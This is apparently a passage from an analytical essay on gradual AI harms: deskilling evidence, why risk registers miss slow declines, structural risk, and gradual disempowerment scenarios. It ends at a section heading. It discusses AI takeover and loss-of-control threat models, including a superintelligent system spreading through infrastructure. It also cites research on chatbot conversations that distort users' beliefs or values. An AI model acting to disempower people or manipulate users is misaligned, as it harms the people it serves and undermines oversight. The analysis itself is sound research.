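The largest long-term study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce any restriction on AI, so the paper looks for signs of AI use in how people practise. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The paper's explanation is that these contests select for people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. The study is observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the slower progress.

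*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. AI companies have detailed records of how millions of people use their products, but these records show people applying skills they already have and reveal almost nothing about whether they are acquiring new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

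### Dependence

The most direct test of dependence is to take the system away and measure how people perform without it. The Norwegian study did this on a small scale, and the doctors' detection rates stayed close to their starting level. But these doctors had learned colonoscopy without AI, and most had used it for only a hundred to a few hundred examinations. A clinic that had spent ten years hiring doctors who trained with AI from the beginning might fare worse.

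In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants asked AI for help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked for help did worse than those who didn't once it was no longer available. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of this difference may reflect existing differences between them rather than an effect of using AI.

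Most of the other research on dependence concerns individuals and their feelings. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants. The researchers assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and spent less time with other people. The researchers did not control daily use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The conditions they did control had mixed effects; for instance, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

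Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude to look for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Such conversations became more common over the period studied, and users tended to rate them more favourably than others. The analysis identified the potential for harm in a conversation but did not follow users to see what they did next, and it falls far short of testing gradual disempowerment.

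Neither study measures whether an organisation's alternatives to AI have deteriorated. A person may feel attached to a chatbot and still manage well without it.

### When losing a skill is a harm

A bookkeeper who used to add up long columns by hand may have lost the skill, and a younger one may never have learned it. This doesn't matter much if spreadsheets are always available and nobody needs to check them by hand.

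Medical training shows why it still helps to distinguish lost skills from skills never learned. *AI as Teammate* describes a lost skill as easier to fix, at least in principle, because the practice that AI displaced can be brought back. A person who never learned the skill has no earlier level to recover and no earlier test result to compare with, so an employer may not realise that anything is missing. Most of the experimental evidence is about this less visible problem. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, for example, had not lost any skills, and their employers would have seen only that the code worked.

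Whether a missing skill matters depends on what people still need it for. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that shifting effort away from a task becomes unsafe when institutions do not preserve the abilities people need if the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. A misleading AI is the hardest case, because people have to notice that it is wrong while it still appears to work. This is why Shen and Tamkin were concerned about the errors their participants could not find. People also need some skills to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a student who does not understand them will struggle with algebra.

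In colonoscopy, it is possible to estimate roughly when the gains would outweigh the loss. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a report by the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at the hospitals that adopted AI. Suppose a hospital gains those 4 points whenever AI is on and loses the full 6 points of the Polish study whenever it is off. If p is the proportion of examinations with AI, the hospital breaks even when:

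4p = 6(1 − p), so p = 0.6

If AI were used for more than 60% of patients, more patients would have their growths found than before AI arrived, and below that share fewer would. The figures come from different countries, and the decline in skill measured in Poland may not be real, but the calculation shows that the same decline can accompany better or worse care overall. Even if AI were used for 90% of patients, those examined without it would be worse off than before.

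A skill can also matter to the person who has it, whatever its effect on the work. Chalkidis and Søgaard count it as a harm in itself when people lose the meaning they find in mastering something. A programmer who no longer understands the code may be just as productive but enjoy the job much less.

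## What happens when a gradual harm is scored as a risk

Suppose a hospital's cancer screening service starts using AI in every session. Its clinicians stop reading scans on their own, and every quarter their unaided skill falls by 2% of its current level. The service measures this with a quarterly test in which clinicians look for abnormalities with the AI switched off. It sets their score from just before the AI arrived at 100, so after n quarters the index is:

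skill = 100 × 0.98ⁿ

The index is 92.2 after one year, 85.1 after two and 78.5 after three. By then the clinicians miss more than a fifth of the abnormalities they would once have found unaided.

The service also reviews its risk register every quarter, and managers reassess a risk if its measurement has changed by at least 5% since the last review. The index falls by 2% each quarter, so they never reassess the risk. After 30 years of decline at this rate, the index would be 8.9 and the rule would still not have required a reassessment.

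The 2% rate is invented. The Polish colonoscopy study found a much larger fall within months, and later studies found no fall. The managers in the example do nothing even though they have good information every quarter. A service that uses AI in every session would normally have no unaided results to review, so the example favors the register.

### Where the scoring goes wrong

To fill in the likelihood column, the managers have to decide what might happen and by when. The NIST template defines likelihood without mentioning a time period, although NIST recommends that organisations use the same period for every entry. The likelihood that skill declines is 100%. The likelihood that it falls below 80 is zero within one or two years and 100% within three.

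Real managers would not know the rate so precisely. Suppose they consider declines of 1%, 2% and 3% a quarter equally likely. The chance that skill falls below 80 is then zero within one year, one in three within two years, two in three within three years, and 100% within six. The process is the same in each case, but a register with a one-year window would record the chance as zero.

If the managers instead record the decline itself, it may no longer count as a risk. The US Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) defines a risk as "a potential future event or condition", which is broad enough to include slow changes. But if the event or condition has already occurred or "is certain to occur", the guide classes it as an issue, which has its own management process. The 2017 edition made the same distinction by requiring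 a risk's probability to be greater than 0 and less than 1.

The distinction is sensible, since nobody needs to estimate the odds of a problem they already have, and the Department of Defense expects programmes to address their issues. But it splits the screening service's harm in two. The skill already lost is an issue, and a minor one after one quarter. The extent and consequences of the further decline are still uncertain, so they belong in the risk register. Managers who have moved the decline to the issue list may think they have dealt with both parts.

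The third problem is the materiality limit, the smallest change or loss that an organisation considers worth acting on. Managers use such limits to avoid investigating every fluctuation. Here, each quarterly loss is below the limit, and the losses shrink from 2.0 index points in the first quarter to 1.6 in the twelfth because each is 2% of a lower level.

If the managers compared each result with the original 100, they would see the index pass the 5% limit in the third quarter, when it reaches 94.1. They miss this because they reset their baseline at every review, which is similar to what ecologists call a shifting baseline. The register cycle encourages this because, as NIST describes it, the agreed response becomes the new current state once it is in place, and the next cycle starts from there. Reviewing the register more often makes the problem worse. A manager who reviewed it only once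 a year would see a fall of 7.8% and react at the first review.

Finally, the decline has no obvious owner. Under *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for its departments and public bodies, updated in 2025, managers own the risks their activities create. The head of screening controls how clinicians spend their sessions, but practice without AI would reduce the number of patients they see, and the head may have a target for that number. The IT department manages the AI supplier but has no say over the rota. The training lead can organise courses but cannot release people to attend them.

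The register may already list the AI as a response to the shortage of clinicians, and it succeeds as one. NIST does warn that responses can introduce new risks, and gives the example of a stricter login procedure that slows people down. Ownership is probably the easiest of these failures to correct, because the hospital could make its medical director accountable for the index.

### An outage entry that goes out of date

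The service does have an entry for an AI outage, in which clinicians would have to work unaided. Suppose the chance of a serious outage is 5% a year, and the damage is proportional to the skill lost, at £100,000 for each point that the index has fallen below 100. The expected loss per year is:

expected loss = 0.05 × £100,000 × (100 − skill)

The managers write the entry after the first quarter, when the index is 98. They record an impact of £200,000 and an exposure of £10,000.

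| Quarter | Skill index | Damage from an outage | Expected yearly loss | Exposure in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | £200,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 4 | 92.2 | £780,000 | £39,000 | £10,000 |
| 8 | 85.1 | £1,490,000 | £75,000 | £10,000 |
| 12 | 78.5 | £2,150,000 | £108,000 | £10,000 |

After three years the expected loss is nearly 11 times the figure in the register. The AI system is as reliable as it was at the start, so the likelihood of 5% is still correct. Only the impact is out of date, so managers who review the entry by checking the system's reliability will find nothing to change.

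They are also unlikely to learn from experience. If a serious outage has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is an 86% chance that three years will pass without one. NIST suggests that organisations review their registers annually and archive risks that no longer matter, preferably with data to justify the decision, and three years without a serious outage could easily look like such data.

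Records of smaller outages could be misleading too. Quinn and colleagues describe a retailer that checks a year of website failures against its limits. The site was down four times for a total of 7.5 hours, and no outage exceeded the four hours allowed. They infer that "the impact of an outage is likely similar to that in previous iterations". This is reasonable for a retailer, whose customers are as able to shop as they were a year earlier, but in the screening service an outage of the same length does more damage every quarter.

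If the register had a minimum exposure for entries, the outage might never be recorded. With a minimum of £25,000, it would not qualify when the managers first assessed it. Its exposure would be about £29,000 by the third quarter, but the hospital would add it only if somebody assessed it again.

### Four possible repairs

The managers could record a threshold crossing, such as "unaided skill falls below 80 by the end of the third year". People can estimate the likelihood of that event. But the skill index falls from 80.1 in the eleventh quarter to 78.5 in the twelfth, so the entry shows no harm at one review and the full harm at the next, even though the cost of an outage rises only from £1.99 million to £2.15 million. The managers also need a new entry once skill has crossed the threshold.

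Quinn and colleagues point out that impacts often form a continuum, with performance declining gradually instead of stopping. Several thresholds would reflect this better than a single one. If the service set them at 95, 90, 85 and 80, it would receive a warning every third quarter. But the managers would then be tracking a measurement, and the threshold entries would add little to it.

Another repair is to rely on the outage entry but recalculate its impact from the latest test. Its exposure would then rise from £10,000 to £108,000 over the three years, so the register would show the decline in money. This fits NIST's treatment of a vulnerability as a condition that causes no harm until a threat exploits it. Lost skill only partly fits that description. Clinicians who have become worse at reading scans are also less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. This can harm patients while the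 system is running normally, and the outage entry does not count that harm.

It may also lead managers to a response that does not preserve clinicians' skill. Suppose the hospital hires a second AI supplier as a backup and cuts the chance of an outage to 1% a year. The exposure after twelve quarters drops from £108,000 to about £22,000, but the skill index is still 78.5 and falling. The backup might be a good purchase if outages were the only harm. But if clinicians also need their skill to check the AI, the register shows an improvement while the service becomes more dependent on its suppliers.

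A key risk indicator measures the decline more directly than either of these entries. If the service reported the index every quarter against a fixed limit of 95, it would receive a warning in the third quarter. NIST recommends measuring even accepted risks to check that they stay within limits. Quinn and colleagues add that when an indicator passes its limit, the organisation should re-evaluate the risk and adjust its controls.

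Measuring the decline reliably is difficult. Suppose the clinicians originally found 80% of the abnormalities in the test. The service would need about 4,900 readings of abnormal scans in each of the two tests to have an even chance of detecting a single quarter's decline at the 95% confidence level. It would need only about 50 in each to detect the whole three-year decline. Both figures assume that the readings are independent, so a real service would probably need more. A fixed baseline therefore lets the service detect a slow decline with far fewer readings, and also prevents the managers from overlooking it.

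Limits can also move. Quinn and colleagues allow managers who cannot bring a risk within tolerance to renegotiate the tolerance with more senior managers. A service that reached 94 might decide that 90 was acceptable, and later that 85 was. Each decision could be defensible if the AI allowed the service to screen more patients, but after several such decisions the limit would be falling along with the results it was meant to protect.

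The fourth repair is to lengthen the time window. The forecast fall in skill is 7.8% over one year and 55% over ten, so a longer window raises the impact score. But if the service uses the same window for every entry, as NIST recommends, the other scores change too. The chance of at least one serious outage rises from 5% over one year to 14% over three and 40% over ten. With a long enough window, most familiar risks become probable, and the likelihood column no longer helps managers rank them. A ten-year forecast also assumes a constant rate of decline, but the rate would depend on how much practice clinicians still get.

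The managers could avoid forecasting by comparing each result with the one from a year earlier. They would see a fall of 7.8% and react. But if skill were declining by 1% a quarter, the yearly change would be 3.9%, and they would again never react. If they compared each result with the original 100, they would react even to this slower decline, in the sixth quarter.

### Whether a well-kept register would cope

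A defender of registers could blame the managers for all of this. They chose the 5% limit and the moving baseline, and they failed to update an entry whose impact depended on a number they measured every quarter. A competent risk manager would have noticed the decline within a year.

Official guidance gives this defence considerable support. In *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government warns that risks which seem insignificant on their own can cause great damage when they interact. It recommends that reports to boards show trends and support early warning indicators, and that departments rate consequences by the worst credible scenario. A manager who followed this advice when the AI arrived would have imagined an outage among clinicians badly out of practice and recorded a much larger impact than £200,000.

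Similarly, NIST in the US suggests a separate entry for risks that might coincide, such as a website and a customer help desk failing together, so the service could add one for an outage during a period of low skill. Quinn and colleagues cite the 2008 banking crisis and the 2003 power blackout in the north-eastern United States, in which several moderate events cascaded into a national emergency. They argue that organisations should use the same methods to track the risks created by such interdependence as they use for simpler risks.

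In the screening case the defence is correct. The format allows a hospital to keep a register with an entry for unaided skill, a fixed baseline and an accountable owner, and that register would give a warning in the third quarter. But the warning depends mainly on a decision, made outside the register, to start testing clinicians without AI before the system is introduced. The standard columns do not prompt anyone to do this.

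The UK government's advice on plotting trends applies to principal risks, meaning those that could seriously affect an organisation's performance or reputation. A department would therefore have to recognise a slow decline as serious before the advice applied. Even then, the advice would not be mandatory, because it is one of the guidance's supporting principles.

Quinn and colleagues recommend comparing past estimates with actual outcomes, which should expose an outdated impact figure. They note that organisations rarely do this in cybersecurity. For the screening service, the comparison would be possible only after an outage had done the damage. Guidance documents cannot show whether many organisations keep their registers as carefully as the defence requires.

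### Listing deskilling without tracking it

Adding deskilling to a standard list of risks would solve part of the problem, because managers would no longer have to think of it themselves. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) compiled such a list for workplace AI agents, systems that pursue goals with some independence. They were concerned that incident databases contain only harms that somebody reported, and so tend to miss the gradual loss of professional skills. To find risks before any harm was visible, they had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, write scenarios of what could go wrong, based on descriptions of 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations.

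The model produced 8,356 scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues combined them with 233 documented incidents and failures to build a taxonomy of 15 categories. "Capability erosion" was the second most common category among the generated scenarios, with 1,782 (21.3%). In 97% of these, the AI assisted a worker instead of replacing one. Most of them (1,420) were about workers who stop checking or questioning what the agent produces. La Malfa and colleagues caution that the percentages describe only their scenarios, not how often the risks occur in real workplaces.

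Workers seem able to use the list. When 26 of them sorted five scenarios each, they found a suitable category 97.7% of the time. Judging a risk's severity is much harder than categorising it. The model labelled 79% of the capability erosion scenarios "limited", the second-lowest of four severity levels, and almost none "critical", but it labelled 88% of the scenarios about agents' erroneous actions "high" or "critical". An organisation that copied these labels into its register and started with the most severe risks would reach deskilling late, if at all.

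La Malfa and colleagues interpret the low ratings as a sign that the harm is gradual and easy to miss, but the ratings are equally consistent with the harm being minor. Each rating applies to a scenario for a single task, so it probably does not reflect what happens when the same people lose skill across many tasks for years. The validation does not show which interpretation is right, because it did not measure severity. Forty-five workers judged a sample of the scenarios, and a second language model judged all of them, on ten other measures such as plausibility and usefulness.

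La Malfa and colleagues propose that organisations use the taxonomy as a "living risk register" and update it as agents and working practices change. They also recommend regular skill assessments and monitoring of "deskilling trajectories", both of which the screening service needs, but they do not specify a test, a baseline or a limit. If the service copied the category into its register, the entry might read "Capability erosion: clinicians rely on AI and lose the ability to judge scans; severity limited". Managers could write that entry in the first quarter, when the index was 98, and leave it unchanged in the twelfth, when the index was 78.5.

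## Harms that appear in no single organisation's register

A register lists threats to the objectives of the organisation that keeps it. A hospital whose clinicians lose skill harms its own patients, so it has a reason to record the loss, even if the loss is awkward to enter in its register. Other harms arise from the decisions of many organisations, and most of the damage from each decision falls outside the organisation that made it. Such a harm can be serious for a profession or a country and still be a minor entry in every register, or missing from all of them.

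### Accidents, misuse and structure

Dividing AI risks into misuse, such as faking videos for political purposes, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road, leaves out structural harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, so policymakers try to stop the malicious user or correct the careless engineer and overlook the conditions that made the harm likely.

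Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the effects of structure with the European railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause the war and widen it. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but a technology could have this effect even if it worked as intended and nobody misused it.

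AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and said its plausibility remained to be seen.

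"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) compares a structural risk to an avalanche, because a change in one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the risk. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. The description column of a register, which runs from a cause to an effect, is better suited to recording what set off the snow.

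An ordinary accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Although the unit could have listed the disabled brake in its register, it could hardly have assigned an owner to competition in the car industry.

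### A hundred firms that stop training

A large harm can go unnoticed when many organisations each record only their own part of it. Suppose 100 law firms each train 10 juniors a year and hire 10 newly qualified lawyers a year from a common pool. AI can now do the routine work that juniors learn from. A firm that stops training saves £300,000 a year, and each unfilled vacancy costs a firm £100,000. Newly qualified lawyers move freely between firms, so a shortage affects all the firms equally. The table ignores the delay before a shortage appears.

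| | One firm stops training | All 100 firms stop |
|---|---|---|
| New lawyers per year | 990 | 0 |
| Loss of supply | 1% | 100% |
| Yearly saving for a firm that stops | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Yearly cost of vacancies to each firm | £10,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Yearly cost of vacancies to all firms | £1,000,000 | £100,000,000 |

A firm that stops training saves £300,000 a year and removes 1% of the supply. Its own share of the resulting shortage is a tenth of a vacancy, which costs it £10,000 a year. These figures are the same however many other firms have already stopped. But if all 100 stop, each firm is £700,000 a year worse off than when they all trained.

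Each firm's register scores only the 1% of its loss that the firm controls. Even if every firm treats that loss as certain, each register shows an exposure of £10,000. The 100 registers add up to £1 million, a hundredth of the real cost. Merging them would not reveal the other £99 million, which the firms impose on one another. That cost does not threaten the objectives of the firm that causes it.

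Suppose each firm recorded the cost to the whole profession. Each would write down £1 million and the total would be right, but only because every vacancy in the example costs the same. In a real profession, a 1% shortage might have little effect, while a 50% shortage might make it unable to function. If the total cost grew with the square of the shortage, a 1% loss would cost the whole profession only £10,000. Each firm would record that figure if it assumed that the other 99 would keep training, and the registers would again add up to £1 million.

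A firm could also list the shortage as an outside threat with an impact of £1 million. This entry would be accurate, but the firm could do little about the cause. If it raised salaries and attracted lawyers from its rivals, its register would show a successful response even though the profession had gained no lawyers.

The problem is less severe if trainees tend to stay. Once the other firms have stopped training, a firm that keeps more than three of its ten trainees gains by training them, because each one who stays fills a vacancy that would otherwise cost £100,000. But the firm has little reason to train them until the shortage appears, and by then it may have few senior lawyers with time to teach.

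A professional body or a ministry could record the whole loss if the supply of lawyers were one of its objectives and firms told it how many people they trained. Financial supervisors do something similar for risks that no single bank's accounts show. The law firm figures are invented. Experiments suggest that learners gain less skill when AI gives them finished answers, but the experiments do not show whether employers are cutting back on training.

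### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and explicitly excludes a combination of events that is bad only in total. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* argues that this definition leaves out one way AI could cause such a catastrophe.

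Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system whose goals conflict with human survival causes an existential catastrophe. The system spreads through the infrastructure that connects modern societies, and each increase in its power makes the next one easier. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems weaken societies before the final shock, though none of these systems is an existential threat by itself.

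Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. The already unstable markets collapse, and people riot instead of cooperating because they no longer trust official information. Governments are too occupied with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

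An electricity company in this story would probably have listed a cyberattack in its register. It would have based its damage estimate on earlier blackouts, when people still mostly believed the authorities. A media regulator might have listed fake videos without considering how they would affect a country during a blackout. The hospital in the screening example could correct its outage entry because it had measured its own clinicians' skill, but to correct its entry, the electricity company would need information about trust, employment and markets that other organisations hold.

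Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that past civilisations were much less connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can now become a global one. This makes a worldwide crisis more plausible but does not establish that it would be permanent, since economies around the world recovered from the disruption of the pandemic.

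Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting changes, arguing that the complexity is a reason to develop better monitoring, with a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Centralised control would still be appropriate for the decisive risks. Separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps between them, which Kasirzadeh calls "the risk fragmentation problem". The proposal does not specify at what level any of these disruptions becomes critical, which is the hardest practical question. The 2040 story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations to test the idea further.

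### How people could lose influence without a catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might never lead to a collapse. In *Position*, the version of their paper published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, they argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a practical reason to keep its population healthy and educated. It may also have moral and legal reasons, but on this argument those would not be enough by themselves.

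A reader's comment on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit's reply to critics, makes a similar point about natural resources. A government that depends on skilled workers for its revenue is likely to pay for schools, roads and perhaps hospitals. If it can live on gold from mines near its ports, it has less need to pay for these services.

AI then begins to replace people. When it becomes cheaper or better than they are at some task, employers and officials come under pressure to use it, and those who refuse lose out to those who adopt it. The law firms faced the same problem on a smaller scale. In the economy, people lose their wages and the chance to make decisions at work. In culture, AI produces a growing share of what people read and watch, and some of it may spread because it exploits human weaknesses. In government, AI takes over administration and security work,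 so the state may become more efficient while citizens have less say in what it does.

People might hope to use one kind of influence to protect another. For example, voters who were losing their jobs could elect a government that taxed AI companies or reserved some work for humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies to use their wealth against such measures. If the companies succeeded, they could replace more workers with AI and grow richer. Voters might also form their opinions partly from AI-written material.

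Each step towards automation could look like a success to the organisation that takes it. A tax office that automates its decisions may collect more revenue with fewer errors, but its objectives probably do not include keeping enough experienced officials for citizens to argue with. If every public office does the same, citizens lose a means of influence that no office had recorded as its responsibility.

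*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) also links this to deskilling. Each time institutions bypass human judgement, they become less able to exercise it. Eventually people lack the expertise or the standing to contest a machine's decision, even though they still vote and hold office. This is plausible, but existing studies of deskilling do not show whether officials are losing the ability to govern.

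The early stages may be hard to tell from ordinary competition. *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic study of chatbot conversations, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. A worker would then lose a contract to another worker who used AI, and employment figures might barely change.

### When delegation becomes disempowerment

People often delegate decisions without losing power. Shareholders, for example, leave most choices to a company's managers but can replace them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. The paper uses a hypothetical scale of human influence from 0 to 1, but notes that a low score describes only the present state.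 The paper also leaves open how influence is distributed, so the score could be high even if a small group of people held most of the power.

The second condition is harder to check. The British monarchy kept its formal authority after losing its real power. The tax authority still collects money in the name of the monarch, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. The monarchy's decline included sudden conflicts, such as those that led to the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the flight of James II in 1688, but somebody who recorded only such conflicts would miss much of the change between them.

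*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without controlling the AI systems. On this view, the number of decisions people have handed over to AI would be a poor measure of disempowerment. It would be better to measure whether people can still get a different outcome when they want one.

### Objections to the gradual scenarios

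Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating the public as onlookers. In their scenarios, feedback only makes the problem worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI.

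Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and may be better able to absorb job losses. China's Communist Party can restrict how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Some countries might therefore limit AI while others become dependent on it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect the technology itself, perhaps before it arrives.

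History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist, but gives less reason to expect that resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this source of influence. Resistance may therefore have the best chance early, when the harm is still small and hard to demonstrate. Differences between countries may not last either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who said that the United States would take up autonomous weapons if its adversaries did and gained a speed advantage.

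Jedlička does not rule out that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently from nowhere. Jedlička also warns that although past societies corrected themselves, the next one may not, especially if AI is cognitively superior to people.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson suggests postponing most work on the gradual loss of human influence, because its slowness would give people time to understand the problem and use powerful AI against it. He considers work on preventing a sudden AI takeover urgent, since it might be too late to respond once the takeover became apparent. Davidson also argues that well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control over what happens by making better decisions than they do.

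Slowness helps if somebody is watching and able to act, but the managers in the screening example had accurate results every quarter and still did nothing. With gradual disempowerment, there may be no manager responsible for the results. The process could also reduce people's ability to respond while the evidence accumulates. Davidson's advice therefore depends on whether the evidence accumulates faster than people lose that ability. Waiting would be safer if governments had already begun to measure human influence and decided what change would make them act.

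Kulveit uses the term "shell game" for a related problem, in which experts in each field rely on a solution from a field that somebody else studies. An economist may assume that the state will redistribute income, while a political scientist assumes that people will remain powerful because they own the wealth. Registers can encourage the same habit, because an entry that names another organisation's action as its safeguard looks complete even if that organisation has no plan to take it.

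Several commenters on Kulveit's reply were unconvinced. One expected AI to advance faster and power to become more concentrated than the scenario assumes, which would leave little time for a gradual process. Another wanted a detailed account of how a particular state or democracy might change over five years, instead of short examples that each illustrate one abstract claim. This request is reasonable, because without such an account it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

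Another question in the discussion was why modern economies support so many people who do not work. If institutions looked after only those they needed, pensioners would fare much worse than they do. One answer was that people who take part in the economy care about relatives who do not. This explains the present situation, but pensioners and others outside the economy might lose some of that protection if hardly anybody took part. This answer also suggests that affection and voting rights affect how institutions treat people, independently of economic usefulness.

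### Gradual loss of control as a flowchart

Risk analysts could try to make the hypothesis more precise by drawing it as a sequence of causes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and gradual loss of control. For each risk, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one scenario to show where somebody could intervene.

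For biological weapons, the hazard is a capable AI model, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is "AI displaces human labour", and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. In this second scenario, which comes from work on gradual disempowerment, AI becomes widely used, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford basic necessities.

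Chin uses ISO's definition of an event, which includes a change in circumstances, so labour displacement qualifies. But a weapon is released at a particular moment, after which an investigator can say that the event has occurred, while labour displacement might take decades, with no obvious point at which to move from the second box to the third. Chin recognises this difficulty with environmental damage from data centres, where "there is no single event that triggers the harm", but does not say the same of labour.

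The flowchart also conflicts with Chin's own description of the risk. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and as the work of many agents, and says that structural risks often involve feedback loops. Yet in the flowchart's economic scenario, harm proceeds through a series of steps. The flowchart omits a feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues consider essential, in which companies use their new wealth to change the law and then replace more workers. It also leaves out culture, the state and the resistance that Jedlička expects.

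These omissions affect which responses seem sufficient. Chin suggests managing AI's integration into society and making sure that people's social and economic needs are met. A guaranteed income would keep people able to afford food, but it would not restore the influence they lose in the milder version of gradual disempowerment. Chin also classifies the harm as "internalized", meaning it falls mainly on those directly involved. This is hard to reconcile with the training example, in which 99% of the cost of each firm's decision falls on other firms.

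Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical precedent. A large sell order and the way trading algorithms reacted to it helped to wipe almost $1 trillion from US share values, though prices recovered within half an hour. Chin stresses that traders had spent years adopting the algorithms that made this possible. The case fits Kasirzadeh's hypothesis better than Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which does not require a crash.

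Chin acknowledges that each flowchart covers only one scenario and assigns no probabilities. A flowchart can still be useful because it makes assumptions visible, so others can dispute them. An analyst could add arrows for political influence and public resistance and ask under what conditions each would be stronger, which would make the flowchart more like a model of a system than a row in a register.

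### Whether better risk scores would help

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that no improvement to risk assessment would solve the problem. Regulators who classify AI systems by risk assume that they can list the harms in advance, that causes will keep working the same way, and that regulation will not change the situation much. Paz thinks all three assumptions fail for AI because companies, users and regulators keep adapting to one another. Harm may come from a combination of individually acceptable parts, or it may appear only after a long delay or move to a place that nobody is monitoring.

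Suppose a regulator noticed the shortage of lawyers and required every firm with more than 50 staff to train juniors. Some firms might split into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. Others might keep the trainee job title but give AI the tasks that trainees learn from. Official reports would show that almost every firm was complying, although the supply of capable lawyers had hardly changed. Paz calls this "compliance without control", and warns that the organisations with the most resources for compliance may also be the best at appearing to comply.

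Paz goes too far in saying that no amount of refinement could make the existing approach effective. The screening service could detect its own decline with a fixed baseline and a limit, and both fit within ordinary risk management. Paz's criticism is more convincing for the law firms. More accurate scores would not help there, because each firm can calculate its own exposure perfectly and the total will still be wrong by a factor of 100. Paz's paper is a policy argument and does not test how often regulation displaces harm instead of reducing it.

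Paz would have regulators map who makes each decision, where incentives conflict, and which feedback loops increase or limit the harm. They could then simulate a proposed rule before introducing it. Paz values simulations for revealing unexpected reactions, not for predicting the future. In the law firm example, a simulation could vary the share of trainees who stay with the firm that trained them. It might show that a rule firms could avoid by splitting up worked less well than a training levy that every firm paid and only firms that trained juniors could claim back.

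## How AI laws, safety frameworks and incident databases select for events

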